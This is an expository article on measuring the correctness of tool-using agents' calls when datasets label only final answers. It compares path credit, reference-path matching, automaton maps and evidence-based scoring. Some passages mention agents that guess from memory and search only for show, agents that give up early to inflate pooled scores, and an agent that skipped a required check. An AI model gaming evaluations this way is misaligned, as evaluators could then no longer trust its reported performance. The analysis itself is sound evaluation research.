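# Scoring an agent's tool calls when only the final answers are labelled

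## Tool calls, final answers and the missing labels

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A tool-using agent is such a model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request to software such as a search engine, code interpreter or database, and the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Each request is a tool call. Developers build agents this way because a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training and it can make arithmetic mistakes, while a search engine can find newer information and a calculator does arithmetic reliably.

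*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides one turn of the agent's loop into five steps. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, checks the proposal (for instance, against the tool's required format) and executes it. Execution changes what the agent will see on the next turn. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

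Researchers call "Which city is the birthplace of the architect who designed the Sydney Opera House?" a two-hop question, because one has to find the architect before looking up the birthplace. An agent might reason that it needs a name, search for the architect, read that he was Jørn Utzon, search for Utzon's birthplace, read "Copenhagen", and give that as its answer. The full record of the attempt, with the reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and answer, is called a trajectory. An action is one step that the agent chooses, here usually a tool call.

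An agent's tool calls and its final answer can be scored separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a question-answering agent, the outcome is the answer. Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the agent's last answer matches the labelled one. Tool-invocation accuracy is the share of tool calls that are correct, which can't be calculated until someone defines a correct call.

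### How a call can go wrong

An agent makes several decisions at once when it calls a tool. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists three: whether to use a tool, which tool to use, and which arguments to give it. An argument is a value that the agent passes to the tool, such as a search phrase. The timing of the call also matters.

Whether to call a tool is the hardest of these to judge from a transcript, since a needless search looks just like a needed one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes current agents as calling tools indiscriminately, even when the model could have answered directly. Anthropic had to deal with both needless and missed web searches in its own assistant, which should search for the weather but not for who founded Apple. It took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test to reach a tolerable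 balance. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested voice agents on cases that do or do not require a tool, and found most models more reliable when a call was necessary. Even GPT-Realtime-1.5, one of the more balanced models, was right on 85.2% of the cases that needed a call and 73.1% of those that did not.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) run the model on each question without the tool, and count the question as needing the tool if the score falls below an acceptable level. They then run the model again and make it use the tool. The open model GPT-OSS-120B needed web search on 350 of 500 requests to describe a person, place or thing, and search improved its factual score on 44% of those 350. On the 150 that didn't need search, searching lowered the score 32% of the time. Such gains and losses can cancel out in an average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without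 search and 0.86 when it had to search every time, but a policy that picked the better of the two runs for each request would have scored 0.94 while searching on only 39% of them. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the policy chooses in hindsight between two noisy scores. Still, the overall score is almost no guide to which individual searches helped.

Errors in the choice of tool are easier to spot. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) distinguishes an agent that picks an existing but unsuitable tool from one that calls a tool that does not exist. It also distinguishes leaving out a required field or adding an irrelevant one from filling the right field with the wrong value. For the question above, a search for the designer of the Sydney Harbour Bridge uses the right tool and the right field but a wrong value. Lin and colleagues point out that a plausible but wrong argument can still return a result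 that looks valid, and the agent may then build on it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, reports that when a user's request lacks a required detail, models tend to make one up instead of asking.

An agent can choose the right tool but call it too early, for example by searching for the architect's birthplace before it has the architect's name. *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, uses the term "inaccessible call" for a call made before an earlier step has supplied the input the tool needs. Such calls dominated the invalid calls made by the models it tested. A mistimed call also tends to cause other errors. In *ToolCritic* (2025), which sorts the tool errors of dialogue systems into eight types, a premature call may lead to missing arguments, so the system flags only the primary error in a turn. Anyone who counts errors call by call has to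 decide in a similar way which related errors to count as one.

Two other faults can appear next to a call in a transcript and ruin the final answer even when the call itself was correct. First, the tool may fail. *CRITICTOOL* lists timeouts and missing permissions as environment errors, and a search that times out may have been the right search. Second, the agent may misread what the tool returns. *Beyond the Leaderboard* takes this category from research on testing web-service tools and separates it from choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong input.

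### Why only the answer carries a label

Tool calls can go wrong in many ways, but few datasets label each call. According to *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), benchmarks for research agents usually pair queries directly with answers and leave the agent to search the live web. GAIA, a widely used set of questions for general assistants, matches short answers against a key, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026). The survey describes checks on the final response as fast, inexpensive and easy to automate, but as offering little insight into the decisions that led to it.

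Labelling steps takes more work than labelling final answers because step labels can't be reused. Once someone has written down "Copenhagen" as the answer to a question, a few lines of code can grade every agent that attempts it, but each new run needs its own step labels. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this takes. Its dataset covers 200 tasks, each attempted by five models, and the resulting 1,000 trajectories contain 8,509 steps. Two experts labelled every step independently, which produced about 17,000 judgements before any disagreements were settled. Each annotator had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had to complete a tutorial and pass a test. Pilot work had shown that steps in the more complex environments were often ambiguous, so the annotators could also consult official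 solutions and labels from three strong models. The two experts' labels still differed on roughly one step in nine.

Most questions have several good routes to the answer, so a single list of the right calls, written down next to the answer, would leave some out. An agent could find Utzon's birthplace by opening an encyclopedia article on the Opera House and following a link, without either of the two searches above. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system that builds practice environments for training agents, notes that an agent may make independent calls that only read data in any order, and that a setting such as the maximum number of results can differ between equally valid runs. Anthropic found tests that demand a particular sequence of calls too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Yehudai and colleagues add that writing reference paths by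 hand is often infeasible.

Tool outputs also change. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes in its review of how researchers test web agents that two runs on the live web can differ because of their location, their timing or a temporary change on a server. A search phrase that found the right page in spring may find an advertisement in autumn, making any label that depended on that page out of date. *TimeWarp* (2026) warns that changes in the underlying data can make answer labels for live tasks unreliable too. But a fact such as an architect's birthplace stays the same even when the search results about him change. One remedy is to give every agent the same fixed collection of documents, checked by people, as *BrowseComp-Plus* does. This keeps the tool outputs stable, but agents can still take different routes to the answer.

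The last obstacle is that a step's value may not be visible when the agent takes it, which would be true even with unlimited money and web pages that never changed. Fan and colleagues found that exploratory steps were the hardest for models to label. They attributed this to the fact that the usefulness of such steps often shows only later, for example in whether the agent draws on the evidence it retrieved. An annotator who reads only as far as the call may lack the facts needed to judge it, while one who reads to the end knows whether the answer was right and may find it hard to ignore that when judging the call.

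### A warranted call and a right answer

With labels on answers alone, one can estimate the chance that an agent's answer is right. The chance that a given call was warranted is a different quantity. Lin and colleagues keep the two apart in terms of calibration, the property that stated confidence matches actual frequency. Let $c^{\text{inv}}$ be the agent's confidence that a call is warranted and $c^{\text{ans}}$ its confidence in its answer. Calibration then makes two separate demands, for every level of confidence $c$:

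$$\Pr(\text{call warranted} \mid c^{\text{inv}} = c) = c, \qquad \Pr(\text{answer right} \mid c^{\text{ans}} = c) = c.$$

If an agent is 80% sure that each of a hundred tool calls is warranted, about eighty of them should be. Likewise, if it is 80% sure of each of a hundred final answers, about eighty should be correct. An agent can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A dataset that labels only the final answers lets us test the requirement for answers, but not directly test the one for tool calls.

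The distinction is sound, but Lin and colleagues credit it to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which does not contain it. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues measured confidence in final answers only, and their dichotomy is between kinds of tool. They looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of two-hop questions, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.859 to 0.967 after it was trained to search. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.968 to 0.868 after the model was trained to run code. So the type of tool affects how far an agent overrates its answers. The study did not measure whether the searches were warranted.

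In practice, an agent can answer correctly even when its tool calls weren't useful. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that search agents can score well by guessing from memory and searching mainly to confirm the guess. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) measured something similar for agents that query a knowledge graph, a database of facts about named things. For each correct answer given after at least one query, the study checked whether the answer had appeared in any of the tool's responses. Across 3,531 test questions and six variants of the agent, correct answers that appeared in no response outnumbered those that did appear by at least three to one. The test is a little crude, since a response can narrow the possibilities without containing the answer, but the margin is wide enough to allow for many such cases.

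### Four runs at one question

Suppose that one agent attempts the Opera House question four times. Its runs differ because the model samples its words with some randomness.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Final answer | Correct calls, by inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Architect of the Opera House; Utzon's birthplace | Copenhagen (right) | 2 of 2 |
| B | Opera House ticket prices; Sydney ferry times | Copenhagen, from memory (right) | 0 of 2 |
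| C | Designer of the Harbour Bridge; architect of the Opera House; Utzon's birthplace | Copenhagen (right) | 2 of 3 |
| D | Architect of the Opera House; Utzon's birthplace | Aalborg (wrong) | 2 of 2 |

In run C the agent notices that it has looked up the wrong structure and starts again. In run D it finds a page that gives Copenhagen as Utzon's birthplace and Aalborg as the town where he grew up, and it picks the wrong one. Final-answer accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Tool-invocation accuracy, by inspection, is 6 out of 9, or about 67%. The two figures are close only by coincidence. Runs A and D make identical calls but reach different answers, while A and B reach the same answer with no calls in common.

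The count of six depends on the choice to accept a search as correct if it looks up something the question requires. Run B shows that this agent could produce "Copenhagen" without any help, so a stricter reader might reject both of A's searches as needless. A more lenient reader might accept the false start in C, since the agent learned from it and lost little time. Both readers would have understood the transcript correctly, so examining it more closely would not settle their disagreement.

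Researchers who score tool calls have to decide what makes a call correct. Path credit, the convention of counting every action as correct if its path ended in a right answer, needs only the final-answer labels that most datasets already have. Other methods judge a call by whether it matches a reference path, whether it was sensible in context, or how much it raised the chance of success.

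## Crediting every action on a correct path: definition, formula and the case for it

Path credit copies the final answer's label to every call the agent made before it, so if the answer is wrong, every call counts as incorrect. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical study of how to inspect multi-step processes, uses the term "outcome supervision" when a learner sees each full trajectory and whether it succeeded, but gets no labels for individual steps. "Process supervision" adds a label for each step, which a human expert or a formal checker has to supply. Path credit uses the outcome label to fill in the step labels, which puts outcome data in the same form as process data without an expert or checker.

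Of the four runs at the Opera House question, A, B and C ended in the right answer. Path credit counts their seven calls as correct and run D's two as incorrect, which gives 7 out of 9, or 78%. Inspection found 6 out of 9 correct. The totals differ by only one call, but five of the nine labels are wrong. Three calls receive false credit, which is credit for a wrong or useless call because the final answer was right. These are run B's searches for ticket prices and ferry times, and run C's search for the designer of the Harbour Bridge. Run D's two calls are cases of missed credit, because they were sound searches on a run that didn't reach the right answer. Path credit marks the identical searches in run A as correct.

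### From single calls to a score

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives formulas for two common ways to turn labels on single calls into one score for an agent. Tool-use accuracy is the number of correct calls across all trajectories divided by the total number of calls. Step accuracy, meant for chains of reasoning, is the share of correct steps in each trajectory, averaged over all trajectories. The guide counts a tool call as correct if the agent picked the right tool, gave it valid arguments and made the call at an appropriate point. Path credit can use either formula, but a call then counts as correct if its trajectory's final answer is labelled correct.

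Take $N$ trajectories, where trajectory $i$ contains $n_i$ calls, and let $y_i$ be 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Under path credit every call in trajectory $i$ scores $y_i$. The average per trajectory is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} y_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

The $n_i$ cancel, and what remains is exactly final-answer accuracy, which is 75% for the four runs. (A run with no tool calls has nothing to average. If one leaves such runs out, the result is final-answer accuracy on the runs that used a tool.)

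Pooling the calls gives a different figure:

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i y_i}{\sum_i n_i}=A+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,y)}{\bar n},$$

where $A$ is final-answer accuracy, $\bar n$ is the mean number of calls per run, and the covariance is positive when runs with right answers tend to be longer. This is final-answer accuracy with each run weighted by its length. For the four runs it gives 78% instead of 75%, because the longest run happened to succeed. Neither formula contains anything about the calls themselves except how many there were. One could replace every search in the transcripts with a different search, and as long as the answers and the lengths stayed the same, so would the score.

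Weighting by length can also let a single run dominate. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, classified each step of an agent's run by its function. On the questions that one agent got wrong in a hard exam-style benchmark, checking earlier work made up 26.7% of the steps when all runs were pooled, but 3.4% when every run had equal weight. One run supplied 211 of the 217 checking steps. Under pooled path credit, a run that long would add hundreds of "correct" or "incorrect" labels based on one answer.

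### How far off the score can be

The error of path credit depends on three quantities. Let $s$ be the share of all calls that lie on successful paths. Let $f$ be the false-credit rate, the share of calls on successful paths that are in fact wrong, and let $m$ be the missed-credit rate, the share of calls on failed paths that are in fact right. Pooled path credit is simply $s$. True accuracy counts the right calls on both kinds of path, which gives $s(1-f)+(1-s)m$. Subtracting it from path credit leaves

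$$s-\big[s(1-f)+(1-s)m\big]=s f-(1-s)m .$$

In the four runs $s=7/9$, $f=3/7$ and $m=1$, so the error is $3/9-2/9=1/9$, or one call in nine. False credit raises the score and missed credit lowers it, so the total error can be small even when many labels are wrong. The share of calls with a wrong label is the sum of the two terms, $sf+(1-s)m$, which is 5/9 here.

Answer labels do not constrain $f$ or $m$. An agent with a path credit of 60% could have made no correct calls and succeeded only by luck, or made only correct calls and failed for other reasons.

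Path credit can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose two agents each make three calls on every question. A careful agent answers 60% of the questions correctly. All its calls are right on those questions, and 70% are right on the others, where the document it needs may be missing or it may misread what it finds. Its path credit is 60%, but its true accuracy is $0.6+0.4\times0.7$, or 88%. A guesser relies on memory and answers 65% of the questions correctly. Only 20% of its calls are right, whether or not its answer is correct, so its path credit is 65% and its true accuracy is 20%. Path credit puts the guesser five points ahead of the careful agent, although its true accuracy is 68 points lower. Averaging per trajectory gives the same scores because all the runs have the same length.

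An agent can also raise its pooled score by giving up early. Out of 100 questions, the careful agent makes 180 calls on the 60 it gets right and 120 on the 40 it gets wrong. If it stopped after one call on each of those 40, 180 of its 220 calls would be credited, and its path credit would rise from 60% to 82% with no more right answers. If it made ten calls on each instead, its path credit would fall to 31%.

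| Agent | Calls per question when right / wrong | Final-answer accuracy | Pooled path credit | True call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 / 3 | 60% | 60% | 88% |
| Guesser | 3 / 3 | 65% | 65% | 20% |
| Careful, gives up early | 3 / 1 | 60% | 82% | 95% |
| Careful, persists | 3 / 10 | 60% | 31% | 79% |

The last two rows assume that 70% of the calls on failed questions are still right. Any pooled score is somewhat sensitive to trajectory length, because length changes the mix of calls. But true accuracy changes by only about 15 points between giving up and persisting, while path credit changes by about 51. Averaging per trajectory removes the incentive to give up, but it turns the score back into final-answer accuracy.

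### Where the convention appears

The convention has no settled name, and papers that state it outright tend either to use it for training labels or to reject it. The plainest statement comes from robotics. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains a model to detect when a robot's attempt at a task is going wrong, and describes four ways to label each time step. The one it calls "Trajectory", which it attributes to an earlier method called SAFE, labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure and every step of a successful attempt as a success. The other three use the moment of failure, for example by marking only a short window before it. All four treat every step of a successful attempt as fine.

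This labelling is reasonable for a detector, because "this attempt will fail" is true at every step of an attempt that fails. If the same opening moves sometimes lead to success and sometimes to failure, the detector needs contradictory labels to learn the odds. Treating the label as a judgement of the action itself causes a problem, because the two searches that runs A and D share would then have to be both correct and incorrect.

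In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to judge at each step whether an agent operating a website is still on track. They reject the usual labelling, which they describe as "inheriting the final result label", because a failed run may begin with valid actions that also occur in successful ones. Instead, they have a language model read each failed run and find the first critical error that the agent never corrects. The steps before that error are labelled "on track". This reduces missed credit but not false credit, because every step of a successful run, such as run B's search for ferry times, would still count as on track.

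*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) rejects the convention for both successful and failed runs. Its instructions for checking labels forbid calling an action critical "merely because it happened before a successful final answer", or noisy merely because the run later failed.

Path credit is probably more common as an unstated assumption than as an explicit scoring rule. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that most large benchmarks score task success and not the correctness of each call. *When2Call* (2025), a benchmark of when models should and shouldn't call a tool, says that evaluating the final answer or the state of the system "assumes a correct tool call". Such benchmarks don't publish a score for calls, but anyone who takes their results as a measure of how well an agent uses its tools is also inferring correct calls from a correct answer.

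### Milder and stricter versions

It is possible to keep the rule for successes and soften the one for failures. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains robots to ask for help, infers from a successful attempt that no step needed help, but from a failed attempt only that at least one did. During training it combines the scores of all the steps into one score for the attempt, so the model has some freedom to learn which step was to blame. Lin and colleagues describe an assumption that would justify this reasoning, which they call the absorbing-failure convention. If no failed step can be repaired later, a run succeeds only when every step does:

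$$Y=\prod_t Y_t ,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a successful run and $Y_t$ is 1 for a successful step. False credit is then impossible, though missed credit is not, because one bad step is enough to sink a run full of good ones. As Lin and colleagues point out, agents that retry a failed call or change their plan don't satisfy the assumption. Run C recovered from its search for the wrong structure, so it is a counterexample.

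Other versions change what counts as the path. Some agents solve a task by tree search, in which they try a call, back up if it leads nowhere, and try another from the same point. One can then credit only the calls on the branch that reached the right answer and count those on abandoned branches as wrong. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) uses this idea to train a model with data from ToolBench, whose example solutions are decision trees. It notes that earlier training used only the successful paths and discarded the failed branches. It pairs decisions from the successful paths with decisions from the failed branches and trains the model to prefer the successful ones.

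If run C had been a tree search that backtracked after the Harbour Bridge query, that query would lie on an abandoned branch and lose its false credit. Path credit for the four runs would drop to 6 out of 9, the same as the count by inspection, but every call in runs B and D would still have the wrong label. Tree search also adds a new way for good calls to miss credit, because an agent may abandon a branch after a sound search times out or a sensible search rules out a possibility.

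Without a tree search, there is no record of which steps the agent abandoned, so someone has to read the transcript and decide. The annotators for *HANSEL* (2026), a tool that helps people check the work of web agents, marked the steps a reader would need to trace the final answer. They left out steps belonging to a plan that the agent had dropped and that was not part of the path to the answer. This may produce better labels, but it requires people to annotate each transcript.

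The same choice arises when an agent makes several complete attempts. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains programming agents that start again after a failed attempt, and it scores each attempt by the result of its own test. The paper considers giving every attempt in the chain the final result, but a rejected first patch would then earn a reward "solely because a later policy invocation succeeded". When a smaller unit, such as a single attempt, has its own outcome label, using that label limits how far false credit can spread.

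*ToolGate* (2026) narrows credit further, to train a filter that skips unnecessary calls. It asks the agent for its best answer just before and just after each call. A call counts as worth making only if it changed that answer from wrong to right and the run succeeded. Run B's calls would get no credit, because the agent already had "Copenhagen" in memory. The paper acknowledges that the rule may reject calls that help only later. In run A, the agent might still be unable to name the architect's birthplace after searching for the architect, in which case only the second search would earn credit. The method also requires extra queries to the model for every call.

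### Labels on whole runs

Two studies from 2024 look like path credit at first sight because they combine tool use with answer labels. Both are about calibration.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) introduce ProbeCal in *Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents*. Their agent writes a program that calls tools, and the program gets a reward of 1 if its result matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A small classifier learns to predict that reward from the language model's internal representation of the program, which helps the agent choose among several candidates. On a set of mathematics questions about tables, with ten samples per question, choosing both prompts and programs this way raised accuracy from 51.8% to 57.3%. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.035, compared with 0.163 for the better of two methods based on the model's word probabilities.

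ProbeCal labels each program as a whole and doesn't apply that label to the calls inside it. This is enough for choosing a program, since one with a useless lookup and a right result is still a good choice. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take the same approach to longer agent runs. They reduce each run to 48 measurements, such as how the model's confidence changes from step to step, and use them to predict whether the task will succeed. The measurements come from single steps, but the label and the prediction apply to the whole run.

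Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) come closer to judging single calls in *SMARTCAL*. They asked models to state their confidence in their choice of tool at each step, and compared it with how often the final answers were right. More than 90% of the stated confidence fell in ranges where it exceeded answer accuracy, which they took as a sign that the models were overconfident about their tools. To correct for this, they averaged the stated confidence over the steps of each question and built a table of the answer accuracy at each confidence level.

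This comparison judges tool choices by the final answer, so it has path credit built in. Suppose the careful agent stated 88% confidence in every call. It would be perfectly calibrated about its calls, but comparing that confidence with its answers would make it look overconfident by 28 points. Shen and colleagues may still be right about their models. They also tracked tool use directly and found misuse in over 20% of reasoning steps, which is separate from the confidence comparison. But some of the gap they measured could come from what happened after the agent chose a tool, such as a poor search result or a misreading of a good one. Their table is better suited to adjusting an agent's confidence in its answer, because answer accuracy is then the right comparison.

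A calibration study with a label for each call can avoid the problem. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used a dataset that supplies the expected call for each query in *MICE for CATs*, and counted a call as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

### The case for path credit

Path credit's main attraction is that it takes very little labelling effort. *INSIGHT* describes step labels as slow to collect and often subjective, and outcomes as easier to obtain and more objective, though noisier. With just 1,000 outcome checks, path credit could label every step that Fan and colleagues' experts judged by hand, and it could label the next agent's steps in the same way.

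Path credit also doesn't favour any particular route. An agent that reaches Utzon's birthplace by following a link in an encyclopedia article gets the same credit as one that searches twice. *Beyond the Final Answer*, which proposes a way to evaluate the reasoning of tool-using agents, criticises current methods for penalising valid alternative paths. Path credit doesn't penalise any path that ends in a correct answer. It also allows exploration, because it labels a search that found nothing only after the run ends. On the lenient reading of run C, its first search was a useful false start, so one of the three false credits among the four runs was not an error.

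Path credit also avoids relying on a model's judgment of each step. It gives identical labels every time, and anyone with the answers can recompute them. By contrast, when Pan and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same trajectories, pairs of runs agreed on 90.9% of step labels on average.

The answers still have to be graded, and matching them against a key is not always enough. Zhang and colleagues graded theirs with a language model, which agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool calling, looks for cases where a benchmark's grade for a run differs from an expert's. Under path credit, one wrong grade reverses the label on every call in the run.

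Path credit works best as a proxy when agents rarely succeed by luck. An agent can't easily guess a figure that came out last week, or create a reservation in a database without making the call that creates it. If $f$ is close to zero, path credit gives a lower bound, because true accuracy is at least about $s$ and is higher if some calls on failed runs were right. But luck isn't rare in every setting. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents working with images made most of their tool calls on questions that a version without tools already answered correctly.

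Even when luck is fairly common, path credit may still rank agents correctly. The formula for true accuracy can be rearranged as

$$\text{true accuracy}=m+s\,(1-f-m).$$

If two agents have the same $f$ and $m$, the one with the higher path credit also has the higher true accuracy whenever $f+m<1$. This condition only requires calls on successful runs to be right more often than calls on failed runs. The gap in true accuracy is smaller than the gap in path credit. With $f=0.05$ and $m=0.5$, a ten-point gap in path credit corresponds to a 4.5-point gap in true accuracy. Path credit ranks the careful agent and the guesser in the wrong order because their values of $f$ and $m$ are so different. Comparisons are therefore safest between similar agents, such as two versions of one model on the same questions, provided the newer version has not learned to guess.

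The formula also suggests a correction based on a small labelled sample. An annotator could label 100 randomly chosen calls from successful runs and 100 from failed ones, taking each from a different run where possible. These labels would give estimates of $f$ and $m$ to put into the formula, and an estimate of true accuracy with a standard error of at most about five points. The annotator would have to measure the rates again for a new agent or a new kind of question, but 200 labels is a small fraction of what full annotation requires.

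## The view that calls should match a reference

A reference path is a sequence of tool calls that an annotator or a program has marked, before the run, as a solution to the question. An agent's call counts as correct if it matches a call in the reference path. Unlike path credit, this method can label a call before the agent has finished and someone has graded its answer. For the Opera House question, the reference path would be a search for the architect followed by a search for Utzon's birthplace.

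Matching calls against a reference avoids both of path credit's errors. Run B's searches for ticket prices and ferry times aren't in the reference, so they get no credit even though the agent remembered "Copenhagen". Runs A and D make identical calls and get identical labels, even though D ends with the wrong town. A program can do the comparison and will give the same result every time. Unlike step labels, one reference can also be used for every agent that attempts the question.

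A reference can stay correct after an answer label goes out of date. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RestGPT*, tested agents on requests such as naming the director of the day's most popular film. The answer can change from day to day, but the two calls needed to find it stay the same.

The main drawback is the expert time needed to write the references. For *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a team of twelve wrote reference solutions to 248 questions about satellite data. The solutions contain more than 1,300 steps, and the team wrote about 72,000 lines of code to verify them.

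### How strict the match should be

Feng and colleagues compare an agent's run with the reference in four ways. Let the reference use the tools $t^*_1,\dots,t^*_m$ and let the agent use $t_1,\dots,t_n$. Their "exact match" score is

$$\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad \ell=\max\{k : t_i=t^*_i \text{ for all } i\le k\},$$

which is the share of the reference that the agent reproduces before its first departure from it. This is really a prefix match, since an agent can score 100% and then go on to make extra calls. "Parameter accuracy" uses the same rule but requires the arguments to match as well. The "in-order" score allows other calls in between, and measures how much of the reference, starting from its first tool, appears in the run in the right order. The "any-order" score is the share of the reference's distinct tools that appear anywhere in the run.

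GPT-5 scored 69% for tools in any order, 58% in order, 45% on the prefix match and 26% when the arguments had to match too. For a search agent, only the version with arguments is useful. All nine calls in the four Opera House runs use the same search tool, so every run, including run B, would get full marks on the three measures based only on tool names.

Song and colleagues used an all-or-nothing version of the in-order score, called Correct Path Rate. A run passes if it contains the whole reference path in order, with or without other calls in between. The score does not penalize extra calls, so an agent could improve its chances of passing by calling more tools. They therefore also reported how many calls each agent made beyond the length of the reference. Their own agent averaged 0.55 extra calls on requests about films.

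Farn and Shin (2023), in *ToolTalk*, penalise extra calls according to what they do. Let $P$ be the set of calls the agent makes, $G$ the set in the reference and $M$ the set of matches between them. Let $A$ be the agent's calls to tools that change something in the world, such as sending an email, and let $I$ be the calls in $A$ that run without error but match nothing in the reference. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|M|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M|}{|G|},\qquad \text{incorrect-action rate}=\frac{|I|}{|A|}.$$

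A conversation succeeds if recall is perfect and $I$ is empty. The agent can therefore make a needless search without failing, but not send a needless email. On the benchmark's easy conversations, GPT-3.5 succeeded 85.7% of the time even though its precision was 42.4%. On the hard ones, GPT-4 succeeded about twice as often as GPT-3.5 (50% against 26%), but about a quarter of the actions each model took were incorrect.

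Precision is the closest of these to tool-invocation accuracy, because it measures the share of the agent's calls that are correct. It is incomplete without recall, since an agent that makes one correct call and stops has perfect precision. The table shows the four runs' scores for precision and for the prefix match with arguments, counting two searches as a match if their queries mean the same thing.

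| Run | Final answer | Prefix match with arguments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| B | Right | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| C | Right | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| D | Wrong | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The prefix match averages 50%, because run C's first call is a false start and the run gets no credit for anything after it. Precision over all the calls is 6 out of 9, the same as the count by inspection. The reference lists exactly the two lookups that the inspection treated as correct, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. Under Farn and Shin's rule for success, three of the four runs pass: A, C and D. Final-answer accuracy is also three out of four, but the runs with right answers are A, B and C.

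### A map of valid paths

A single reference path is too narrow for a task with several solutions. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) replaces it with a deterministic finite automaton, a map of the task's possible states and the calls that lead from one to another. Any route from the start to a goal is valid. If the agent makes a call that the map doesn't allow in the current state, the scorer records it as harmful and leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can still recover. The scorer then removes calls that had no effect on the state and compares the rest with the "golden" paths, which reach a goal without loops or harmful calls.

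The central measure, Path Correctness, is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, $d$, needed to turn the agent's path $x$ into a golden path $y$:

$$1-\frac{2d}{|x|+|y|+d}.$$

If there are several golden paths, the agent gets its best score among them. To apply this to the Opera House question, one could define the states by what the agent has found so far: nothing, the architect, or the birthplace. Suppose the map has no place for a search about the Harbour Bridge. Run C would then receive these scores on the five CORE metrics:

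| Metric | How it works | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Path Correctness | Edit distance to the nearest golden path | 0.67 |
| Path Correctness–Kendall's tau Composite | Mean of Path Correctness and a score for correct order | 0.83 |
| Prefix Criticality | Starts at 1 and loses more for earlier harmful calls (here the weight halves with each step) | 0.43 |
| Harmful-Call Rate | Share of the remaining calls that are harmful | 0.33 |
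| Efficiency | Length of a golden path divided by the number of calls made | 0.67 |

These scores depend on how the designer draws the map. If the map treats the Harbour Bridge search as a harmless lookup, the scorer removes it, Path Correctness rises to 1 and only Efficiency is less than perfect. With a map that tracks only changes to the outside world, the scorer would remove every search in all four runs, because searching changes nothing.

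Path Correctness can also, strangely, score irrelevant calls higher than no calls. If the map classes Run B's two irrelevant searches as harmful, they differ from the reference in both positions but still score 0.33, while an agent that made no calls would score 0.

The method works better for tasks where a skipped or mistimed step matters in itself. Michelakis and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to check that a rule was in the terms of service before enforcing it. The agent enforced the rule without checking. The final state happened to be right, so an outcome test passed the run, but Path Correctness was only 0.50. Across all their legal compliance tasks, the final state was right every time, so path credit would have counted every call as correct, while Path Correctness averaged 0.41.

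### Matching the evidence instead of the call

An agent can word a search in many ways, so comparing its wording with a reference is awkward. In Farn and Shin's benchmark, a search is instead correct if it returns exactly the same results as the reference search. This works because their tools search a fixed database. On the live web, two good searches for Utzon's birthplace would rarely return identical lists.

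A more flexible rule credits a search if it returns a document that annotators have marked as useful for the question. Some datasets that seem to label only answers have these marks too. *BrowseComp-Plus* has a short answer for each of its 830 questions, but people have also marked an average of 6.1 documents per question as relevant evidence. Of these, an average of 2.9 are "gold" documents, which contain enough to work out the answer. Checking for such labels is a sensible first step for anyone who plans to use path credit.

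Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, used these marks to label every search made by six agents. They counted each search, together with any documents the agent opened before searching again, as one step. A step is productive if it finds a marked document that no earlier step found, redundant if it finds only marked documents found earlier, and unproductive if it finds no marked documents. Depending on the agent, only 6–23% of steps were productive, while 50–70% were unproductive.

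If "correct" meant "productive", even the best of these agents would have a tool-invocation accuracy below 25%. That standard is too strict for hard questions, where a sensible search may rule out a candidate without finding a marked document. It also makes the label depend on the order of the calls, because a productive search becomes redundant when repeated.

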